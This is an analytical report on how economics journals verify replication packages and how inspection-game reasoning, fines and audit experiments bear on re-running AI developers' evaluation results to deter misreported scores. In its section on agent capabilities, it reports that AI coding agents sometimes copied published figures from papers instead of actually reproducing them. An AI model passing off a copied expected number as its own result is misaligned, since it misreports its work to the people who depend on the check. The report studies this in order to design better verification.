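Researchers have been trying to reproduce published economics results since the 1980s, when William Dewald, Jerry Thursby and Richard Anderson asked authors in the *Journal of Money, Credit and Banking* for their data and programs. They concluded that inadvertent errors in published articles were common. Andrew Chang and Phillip Li (2015) tried to reproduce 67 papers from 13 economics journals. Victoria Stodden and colleagues (2018) requested materials for 204 papers in *Science*, which required authors to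 share them on request.

Newer work compares journals before and after they tightened their rules. For *Reproducibility in Management Science*, Fišar, Greiner and colleagues (2023) had more than 700 reviewers check nearly 500 articles from one journal, which in 2019 began requiring authors to disclose data and code. For *Scaling Reproducibility*, Xu and Yang (2026) used AI agents to re-run 384 studies from three leading political science journals, which had adopted a joint transparency pledge partway through the period studied.

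| Study | Rule at the time | Share of papers reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Chang and Li | Varied by journal | 33% without the authors' help |
| Stodden and colleagues | Share on request | 26% |
| Fišar and colleagues, before 2019 | Voluntary sharing | About 7% (12% shared materials, and 55% of those worked) |
| Fišar and colleagues, after 2019 | Disclosure required | 68% |
| Xu and Yang, before the pledge | Weaker or no requirements | 29.6% |
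| Xu and Yang, after the pledge | Archiving required, with some verification | 79.8% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because some studies counted a paper as reproduced if they could "largely" reproduce it, while others required every main result to match. The before-and-after comparisons may also exaggerate the effect of the rules, since old code tends to stop working as software changes and researchers may have become more careful even without the rules.

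Most papers that failed did so because materials were missing. In Xu and Yang's sample, 133 of the 384 papers had no accessible package, and 14 of the other 251 failed. The published version of the management study, *Reproducibility in Management Science* (2024), reports that under the new policy, reviewers fully or largely reproduced more than 95% of articles when they had the data, hardware and software they needed. For 29% of articles, reviewers couldn't get some or all of the data.

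None of these studies separates the benefit of running the code from the benefit of collecting it. Vilhuber and colleagues cite several studies in which at least half of the packages authors posted did not fully reproduce the paper. That suggests unchecked packages are often faulty, though Vilhuber has a stake in that conclusion because the AEA pays him to check packages.

A paper can also pass the check and still be unreliable. Brodeur et al. (2026) reproduced more than 85% of claims from journals with mandatory sharing, but only 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant, in the same direction, when they varied the analysis. *P-Hacking, Data Type and Data-Sharing Policy* (Brodeur, Cook and Neisser, 2022) examined 38,876 test statistics from 1,106 economics articles and found that requiring authors to share data made no difference to signs of p-hacking, which means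 trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. AI developers who report only the result from their best prompt could likewise pass a re-run.

### What journals do about confidential data

Economists often use tax records or company data that they aren't allowed to publish. The AEA still requires them to publish their code, explain how another researcher could get the data, and keep a copy of the data for at least five years. It generally doesn't accept a promise to provide data "upon request" if the authors decide who gets it.

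If the authors can share the data privately, the lab runs the code and then deletes the data, according to the FAQ for the American Economic Association's *Data and Code Availability Policy*.

If the authors can't share the data even privately, the American Economic Association (AEA) may ask someone who already has access to run the code. Its *Policy and Protocol on Third-Party Verifications* requires this person to have had no part in the research and to disclose any conflicts of interest. They must get the code from the AEA, rely only on the README, and report any help they receive. They may contact the authors only to get access to the data, because an author who answers questions by phone could hide gaps in the written instructions. In France, cascad can check some papers through the secure centre that holds confidential government data.

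If nobody suitable can run the code, the lab only reads it, and may test whether the described way of getting the data works. The journal's editor decides whether to publish. In rare cases the AEA relaxes its rules on preserving data, publishing code or helping later researchers, and the article's acknowledgements must disclose the exemption.

People who check AI evaluations could use the same options for hazardous test questions. A government institute that already handles such material could act as the third party, working only from the developer's written instructions.

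### Why journals correct errors without accusing anyone

Most discrepancies that the AEA's lab finds are mundane. The code needs an add-on that the authors forgot to list, or saves a file to a folder that doesn't exist. Sometimes a program is missing, or a few cells in a table come from an older version of the analysis. Authors gain nothing from these mistakes, and many of them stop the code from running but don't affect any published number.

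Accusations are also unnecessary because the paper isn't out yet, so nobody has relied on the wrong number and the authors can easily fix it. The lab trains students to write in an objective, positive and dispassionate tone. The Labor Dynamics Institute's *AEA* manual for the lab treats the first report as "a contract", so authors who fix everything it lists have done their part. None of the four verdicts is a finding of misconduct, and even after the most serious one, the editors work with the authors on a solution. They could send the paper back to its referees, but according to the data editor's guidance, this has never happened.

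This approach encourages authors to cooperate, but it would let some dishonest ones go unpunished. An author who had invented a number in a table could replace it with the correct one and publish. One who had invented the underlying data would probably pass the check, because the code would produce the reported results from the false data. Vilhuber and colleagues acknowledge that a package can be reproducible but wrong, but argue that publishing it makes such problems easier to find later.

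A checker of AI results could be just as forgiving before a release if it recorded every correction. One wrong score is probably an accident, but if the developer's next ten corrections were all to errors in its favor, the checker would have reason to investigate.

### How much of the work AI agents can do

AI can already do much of what the AEA's students do. Xu and Yang's agents reproduced 237 of the 251 political science papers that had accessible packages. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two agents, both running models that are now old, 221 tasks from 54 papers, such as finding a particular coefficient. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the tasks right, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1%. Claude Code got every task right for 78% of papers and Codex for 36%.

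Codex couldn't complete 17.8% of the tasks, often because of the same mundane problems that students report to authors, such as missing add-ons and file paths that existed only on the author's computer. Claude Code fixed these problems itself and completed every task.

Machine learning papers are harder to reproduce because the agent may have to train a model or write missing code. *RECLAIM* gave four agents one central result to reproduce from each of 100 papers. The best agent in each category reproduced the result for 41% of papers that came with code, data and trained weights, 27% of those without weights, and 15% of those without code. Three of the four agents used fairly small open-weight models, so the strongest current models would probably do better.

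In *ReproBridge*, Wang and colleagues tested stronger models, including Claude Opus 5, and got an average success rate of 76.4% with the authors' original code. They used only results that people had already reproduced, which partly explains the higher rate. They then had Opus 5 repair each code package and add an installation procedure, scripts to run each experiment and a guide to the choices involved. With these packages, fresh agents succeeded 92.6% of the time and spent about 20% less on model use. The gap between the best and worst model shrank from 21.6 percentage points to 3.9. A developer that wants outsiders to confirm its scores could prepare its harness in the same way.

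When agents fail, they often stop too early. In RECLAIM, failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average. The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against numbers in the paper. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) traced failures both to agents' errors and to details missing from the papers.

The most worrying failure is that agents copy the published number instead of reproducing it. Alizadeh and colleagues included ten tasks that nobody could complete because data or code was missing. Without the paper, both agents recognised this every time. With the paper, Claude Code recognised it only 63% of the time and Codex 90%, because they tended to take the expected number from the text. The researchers then told the agents to look for defensible analyses that most closely matched the paper. Codex's accuracy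 on these tasks fell to 60%, while Claude Code's was 70%, no lower than before, so merely having the paper seems to have caused Claude Code's errors. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only ten such tasks.

Anyone who uses an agent to re-run an AI evaluation should therefore hide the reported score from it and have a separate program make the comparison. But hiding the whole system card would go too far, because papers also helped agents get code to run. When Codex was given the paper, the share of papers with failed runs dropped from 27% to under 6%. The checker could give the agent intermediate figures, such as the number of tasks or the average length of a run, so it can find its mistakes without knowing the reported score.

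Agents can also look for errors by reading a paper. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured how often models find known errors in economics papers that evaluate policies. The first reasoning models found about 30%. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July one found 99%. The 99% figure comes from papers with one error each, and the models did worse when a paper had more. It also excludes false alarms, which the researchers measured separately with an older model. The models' confidence scores were too unreliable to show which papers still needed a human reader.

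*AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (2026) found that teams with AI assistance detected fewer major errors than teams without it, and that AI working alone reproduced 37% of results. The study used general-purpose language models, so dedicated coding agents might do better, but the finding about assisted teams is a reason to let people finish their own review before they see the agent's.

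### How far the precedent holds for AI

The AEA checks nearly every paper with a computational component, although it gives conference papers only a cursory review and can't run everything. It therefore doesn't have to guess which authors are likely to be wrong, and authors can't avoid scrutiny by making a result look unremarkable. The AEA can check this many papers because it doesn't repeat the data collection. If authors surveyed 2,000 people, the student doing the check runs the analysis on the 2,000 saved answers without interviewing anyone.

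The closest AI equivalent to these journal checks, as to an FDA inspection, is re-scoring saved transcripts. If each of 60 results took as much student time to check as an economics paper, wages would be about $16,000 in total, compared with the earlier estimate of $300,000 for re-running them all. A checker could re-score every result before release and reserve full re-runs for a selected few. The README requirement would also be useful, since the developer would have to link each number in the system card to the files and code that produced it.

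Re-scoring with the developer's own code would miss a bug in that code. In the Reflection 70B case, a student who ran the evaluation code on the saved replies would probably have got the same inflated mathematics scores.

Economists' code usually gives the same answer each time it is run, so a student who re-runs it can expect the numbers to match the published ones almost exactly. By contrast, for 328 of the 1,029 machine learning results that people reproduced for *ReproBridge*, the scores from five attempts had a spread of more than 10% of the published score.

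Journals also control publication, so authors who want their paper to appear accept a delay of several weeks. An AI developer publishes its own system card, often on the day it releases a model. It could promise to withhold a safety score until an outsider had run the package, but it could drop the promise whenever a launch was running late.

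## How often results must be re-run to deter misreporting

A checker who can't delay a release can still discourage misreporting if the developer expects to lose more by getting caught than it gains by getting away with it. The expected loss depends on how often the checker re-runs results, how reliably a re-run exposes a misstatement, and how severe the consequences are for the developer.

### The basic condition

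Suppose a misstatement is worth g to a developer if nobody finds it. If a checker exposes it, the developer loses that gain and also pays L, which covers fines, lost customers and any other cost. The inspection probability p is the chance that the checker picks that result for a re-run, and the detection probability d is the chance that the re-run then exposes the misstatement. On average, misstating the result earns the developer

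(1 − pd) × g − pd × L

Honesty earns zero, so it is at least as good a choice when

p × d ≥ g / (g + L)

If L is four times g, the right-hand side is 20%, so a checker with d at 60% has to re-run at least a third of results. If L only equals g, that share rises to 83%. If L equals g and d is below 50%, even re-running every result wouldn't deter misreporting, because the developer would get away with it more often than not.

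Deterring misreporting takes fewer runs if the checker re-runs many results once rather than a few results many times. With a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, one re-run exposes a five-point misstatement 65% of the time, and five re-runs expose it 86% of the time. When L is 4g, a checker with 60 results needs to re-run about 19 of them once each (19 runs) or 14 of them five times each (70 runs). The saving in total work is smaller than the difference in runs, because rebuilding a harness takes work however many times it is used.

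Other people, such as employees or customers, may also expose the misstatement. If there is a 10% chance of this, the inspection probability needed in the first example falls from 33% to about 19%.

### What false alarms do to the rate

Some re-runs will flag accurate results by chance. If this happens at rate a, and the developer pays L each time, honesty has a cost too. The condition becomes

p ≥ g / (dg + (d − a)L)

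In the first example, a 5% false-alarm rate raises the required inspection probability from 33% to 36%. The effect is larger when re-runs often miss the misstatement. The table shows this for five re-runs of each result the checker picks, with the same run-to-run variation and a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Size of misstatement | Detection probability | Rate needed if L = g | If L = 4g | If L = 9g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
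| 5 points | 86% | 60% | 24% | 12% |
| 3 points | 45% | No rate is enough | 49% | 25% |
| 2 points | 23% | No rate is enough | No rate is enough | 54% |

A developer usually gains less from a small exaggeration, so L is larger relative to g and the bottom row may look worse than it is. But a two-point change that moves a score across a safety threshold could be worth as much to the developer as a ten-point change.

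The checker could use a stricter standard for flagging results. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.25% lowers the chance of detecting a five-point misstatement to 51%, so the re-run rate needed to deter misreporting when L is 4g rises from 24% to 39%. But the expected number of false accusations in a list of 60 accurate results falls from about 0.7 to 0.06.

### When the checker is also a player

So far the checker's rate has been fixed. In an inspection game, the checker also chooses a strategy, and each side tries to anticipate the other. Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation studied such a game in 1962 to see how a treaty inspector should ration a few inspections over a longer period. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys this and later work, including on accounting for nuclear material and verifying reported data.

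In the only stable outcome, or equilibrium, the checker and the developer both act at random, each with probabilities that give the other no reason to prefer one choice. If the checker always re-ran a result, the developer would report it honestly and the checker would be wasting money. If the checker then stopped, the developer would start misreporting, and the checker would want to begin again.

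Suppose a re-run costs $5,000, exposing a misstatement is worth $500,000 to the checker, and a re-run has a 60% chance of detecting a misstatement (d). The re-run is then worth its cost only if the chance that the result is misstated is at least 1.7%. In equilibrium, the developer misstates results at that rate. If the developer's loss from being caught (L) is four times its gain from an undetected misstatement (g), the checker re-runs a third of results, which leaves the developer indifferent between lying and honesty.

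Suppose a new law raises L to 9g. The checker's rate falls from 33% to 17%, but the developer still misstates 1.7% of the time, because that figure depends only on the checker's costs and benefits. George Tsebelis drew attention to this result in 1989, arguing that heavier penalties would change how often police enforce the law but not how much crime occurs. By the same logic, cheaper re-runs would reduce misreporting. If each re-run cost $1,000, the equilibrium rate of misstatement would fall to about 0.3%.

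Weissing and Ostrom (1991) replied that Tsebelis's argument holds only in some cases. It fails, for example, when L is less than two-thirds of g and d is 60%. The developer then gains by lying even if the checker re-runs everything, so raising the penalty past that point does change its behaviour. The argument also depends on the checker re-running fewer results when penalties rise. An organisation with a fixed budget and a rule about how to spend it might not cut back, and then the heavier penalty would deter misreporting.

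In Dresher's version, which adds timing, a checker has money for one re-run, and a developer plans two releases and will misstate at most one result. The checker scores +1 for exposing a misstatement, −1 for missing one and 0 if the developer is honest. The checker's best strategy is to re-run the first release's evaluation with a probability of one third and otherwise save the money for the second. Re-running the first more often would too often leave no money to check the second.

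### Why the checker should announce the rate

A checker can do better by publishing a re-run rate in advance and keeping to it. Michael Maschler introduced this idea in 1966, and game theorists call it inspector leadership. If the checker in the first example announces that every result has a 35% chance of a re-run, the developer does better by reporting honestly. The checker re-runs about 21 of 60 results instead of 20, and the share of misstated results falls from 1.7% to zero.

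Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive inspection games*, finds the same advantage when inspections are spread over time. If the inspector commits to a random schedule, the other party obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain. Developers should therefore never be able to see that a checker's budget for the year has run out. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, extend the approach to inspections that can produce false alarms, where the inspector announces the procedure to the other party beforehand.

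A checker that announces a re-run rate may struggle to maintain it. If the announcement deters misreporting, every re-run will match the reported score, and funders will start to question why they are paying for re-runs. If a developer expects the funding to end after two years without a discrepancy, the re-runs won't deter it from misreporting in the third. Funding the re-runs several years ahead would help. So would using public random numbers, such as those from a national lottery, to select which results to re-run, because anyone could confirm that the checker had followed the rule. The checker should announce the rate but not which results it will select.

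### Many results and few checks

A developer that knows the rule for selecting which results to re-run will misreport in ways that avoid selection. If a checker re-runs only safety results reported within five points of a 50% threshold, a developer whose model actually scores 52% is less likely to be caught reporting 44% than 49%, because the 44% would not be re-run.

Giving results far from the threshold some chance of selection fixes this, and that chance can be fairly low because large understatements are easy to detect. Five re-runs would almost always reveal an eight-point understatement, but a three-point one only 45% of the time. If L is 4g, the inspection probability needs to be about 49% for scores near the threshold and about 21% for those farther away.

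The mixed sample, in which eight results are always re-run and 12 are chosen at random, fails this test. Each of the 52 lesser results has a 23% chance of selection. When d is 60%, that deters misstatement only if L is at least 6.2 times g. If L is 4 times g, the checker needs 18 random re-runs, or 26 in all.

The 12 random re-runs would still deter a developer that cared only about money from falsifying many scores, though it might falsify a few. If the checker investigates everything after finding one misstatement, a developer that is caught loses all its gains and pays 4g. Under this rule, the developer would earn an average of 0.3g from one misstatement among the 52 and about 0.45g from three, but with ten it would lose about 1.1g.

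Results worth more to the developer need more checking. In the next example, each exposed misstatement costs the developer $20 million on top of the lost gain, and d is again 60%.

| Kind of result | Number | Gain from misstating one | Inspection probability needed | Expected re-runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports a safety decision | 8 | $20 million | 83% | 6.7 |
| Buyers rely on it | 14 | $5 million | 33% | 4.7 |
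| Other | 38 | $1 million | 8% | 3.0 |

These varied rates require about 14 re-runs in total. A flat rate would have to be 83%, or 50 re-runs, to deter developers from misreporting the results they are most tempted to misstate. If misstating a safety result were worth $40 million, even re-running every result would not be enough, and the checker would need a better test or a heavier penalty.

Budgets can also fail when many developers misreport at once, because each one that cheats lowers the others' chance of being penalized. Bond and Hagerty (2009) show that when enforcers fix their resources in advance, the same level can support either a low-crime equilibrium or a "crime wave". In AI, the scarce resource would probably be investigators. A checker that re-runs half of all results with a d of 60% exposes 30% of misstatements, which is enough to deter if L is 2.3g. If investigators can pursue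 only a quarter of the discrepancies, 7.5% of misstatements lead to a penalty, and L would have to be more than 12g.

### What a false statement costs under current law

Three laws now set fines that could apply to false safety results.

| Law | What can lead to a fine | Maximum | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation | In force |
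| New York's RAISE Act | The same | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Breaking the rules for general-purpose models, giving the Commission misleading information, or refusing it access to a model | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 |

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) limits these penalties to developers that build the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Only the state's attorney general can sue for them. The ban covers risks such as expert-level help with biological weapons, so reporting a false bioweapons score could violate it, while reporting a false coding score would fall under ordinary consumer law. The ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. New York's amended law, *S. 8828* (New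 York State Senate), contains the same ban and exemption.

Both states set lower maximum fines than they first considered. California's amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exemption, according to a State Assembly analysis. New York also lowered its maximums, which had been $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

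The European fines are much larger. The European Commission's *Article 101* also covers negligence, so a developer could be fined for carelessly giving the Commission a wrong number. A false score in a public system card doesn't automatically count as information supplied to the Commission, but officials could ask the developer to confirm the score, and it would count if the developer did so. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that officials sent their first formal information requests on August 24.

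None of these laws sets an inspection probability. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, says that the law relies on companies to disclose their evidence and gives government bodies the power to verify it, and that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment. The EU can evaluate models itself, but its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Illinois comes closer to a fixed rate because its law, signed in July, requires yearly independent audits of large AI companies, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026), though an audit need not include re-runs.

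Enforcement has barely begun. California's attorney general served a subpoena on OpenAI in September, but the investigation is into incidents involving the company's models, not into its reported scores (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

### How the stakes compare

Nobody has published an estimate of g for a misreported AI result, so any figure rests on assumptions. For example, a developer might have $20 billion in annual sales and a new model that would raise them by 5%. If an honest score would delay the model's release by two weeks for more work on safeguards, a false one would be worth about $38 million in added sales over those two weeks.

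California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. If that were the only consequence of getting caught, the chance of exposure would have to be over 97% to deter misreporting. Raising L to 4g would take more than 150 violations at the maximum fine. The EU's maximum fine for this developer would be $600 million, which would make re-running 10% of results with a d of 60% enough. The actual fine could be lower, because 3% is a ceiling and the Commission has to keep fines proportionate.

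A developer caught misreporting may lose more from damage to its reputation than from any fine. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) studied 585 companies that US regulators had pursued for misrepresenting their finances. For each dollar by which a company had inflated its market value, it lost that dollar when the misrepresentation was exposed, plus another $3.08. Damage to its reputation accounted for $2.71 of that additional loss, and expected legal penalties for $0.36. If AI developers lost money in the same proportion, L would be about 3.1g, and a checker with a d of 60% would need to re-run 41% of results.

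That may be too optimistic for AI. Investors depend on a company's accounts for nearly everything they know about its finances, whereas customers can try a model and may keep paying for it if they like it. OpenAI's sales don't seem to have suffered much from the FrontierMath gaps, although nobody showed that the gaps were misstatements. A developer might suffer more from losing the trust of regulators or its own safety staff.

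The basic condition also assumes that an exposed developer loses its gain. But a developer that releases a model two weeks early has already made the extra sales by the time a checker finishes a re-run the following month. If the developer keeps the gain g even when exposed, the condition becomes pd ≥ g/L. With L at 4g and d at 60%, the required inspection probability rises from 33% to 42%. With L equal to g, only certain exposure would deter misreporting. Re-running safety results before release is therefore worth some extra effort.

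Whistleblowers could partly make up for the weakness of the fines. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report violations to the attorney general. These employees would know about a discarded run or an altered score that a re-run might not reveal.

### What happened when audits became more likely

There seem to be no field experiments on AI developers, but researchers have randomly varied the chance of an audit elsewhere.

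The best-known study, *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007), covered 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Officials told a random group of villages that government auditors would certainly examine their projects. The rest faced the usual chance of about 4%. Engineers later dug samples from the finished roads to estimate what the materials should have cost. About 28% of the spending was missing in villages with the usual audit rate, compared with about 19% in villages told they would be audited.

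A 25-fold increase in the audit rate reduced the missing money by less than a third. Punishment was uncertain even when an audit was guaranteed, because auditors often find poor paperwork without finding proof of theft. In the terms used here, p was 100% but d and L may have stayed low. Villages facing an audit also gave more of the project jobs to relatives of the officials in charge, a favour that auditors were less likely to penalise. AI developers could similarly switch from reporting false scores to using weak elicitation.

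Tax authorities have run larger experiments. In Denmark, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, had a random half of more than 40,000 sampled taxpayers thoroughly audited. The next year, some people in both halves got letters threatening an audit. Evasion was close to zero on income that employers or banks also reported to the government, but substantial on income that only the taxpayer reported. Earlier audits and threatening letters both made people declare more of the income that only they reported, but had no effect on the income that employers or banks also reported.

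The Danish results suggest that a checker who cares only about deterrence should spend little on re-running cheap public tests and much more on re-running private dangerous-capability tests. Scores on public tests resemble wages, because outsiders will probably measure them anyway, and developers' GPQA Diamond scores have mostly held up. Scores on private tests are more like cash income, because outsiders are less likely to measure them.

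The threat of a check can also backfire. In 1995, Minnesota told 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers that it would closely examine their next returns. Slemrod, Blumenthal and Christian (2001) found that people with low and middle incomes then paid more tax than a comparison group, especially if they had income that was easy to hide. But the tax reported by people with high incomes fell sharply. Wealthy taxpayers may have treated the coming audit as a negotiation and reported a low figure as an opening offer. AI developers, who also have good lawyers, might respond to the threat of a re-run in the same way.

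Brazil's government used public lotteries to choose which municipalities to audit. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8%. The effect is modest, but it suggests that audits can work partly by changing what people expect next time.

Small fines can also increase the behaviour they are meant to deter. *A Fine Is a Price*, by Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), describes ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which began charging parents a small fine for arriving late. Late arrivals at those six roughly doubled and stayed high after the fine was dropped. The parents seem to have seen the fine as the price of extra childcare. A company with billions in revenue could see a $1 million fine the same way, although being caught lying about bioweapons carries more shame than picking up a child late.

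### Errors that penalties deter poorly

The analysis so far assumes that developers misstate results deliberately, but an engineer who introduces a scoring bug hasn't weighed g against L. Penalties can still make the company more careful. If 5% of its scores contain errors and a checker would expose a fifth of those, an internal re-run costing $5,000 pays for itself once each exposed error costs the company more than $500,000. But a company that expects punishment for honest mistakes will also be slower to admit them. The good-faith exemptions in California and New York avoid that problem but give companies less reason to be careful.

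Self-deception is harder to deter than deliberate misreporting. A team that works harder on its coding prompts than on its bioweapons prompts may sincerely believe that both scores are fair, so a higher chance of a re-run won't worry it. Rules that require equal effort on both tests would probably help more.

Selective reporting is deliberate, but single re-runs are bad at exposing it. One re-run flags a best-of-five score about 9% of the time and an honest score 5% of the time. Even if the checker re-ran every result, L would have to be about 23 times g to deter selective reporting. Pooling twenty re-runs detects habitual selective reporting about 98% of the time, so if L is four times the combined gain, about a one-in-five chance of facing such a review would be enough to deter a developer.

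Penalties for false statements could also lead developers to publish less. Commenters on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* disagreed about this, and one replied that the ban on false statements does more good than harm provided that companies must give enough detail about catastrophic risk. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, but it gives them a lot of freedom over how much detail to include, and vague sentences are harder to prove false than numbers.

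### Checkers who need the developer's goodwill

A checker that the developer hires and can replace may struggle to re-run results at the announced rate or to report what it finds. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. These firms routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were higher.

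For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than those under the original arrangement to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

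The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much the repeat measurements contributed. Its results do suggest that someone should occasionally re-run the checkers' work too. For AI, a central fund could collect fees from developers and assign the checkers, who would then lose no income by reporting a discrepancy. New York will charge large developers for the cost of administering its law, and could in principle use a similar charge to pay for re-runs. But checkers paid from a central fund would still depend on the developer for snapshots, the harness and logs, and a developer that dislikes one report can be slow to supply them for the next.
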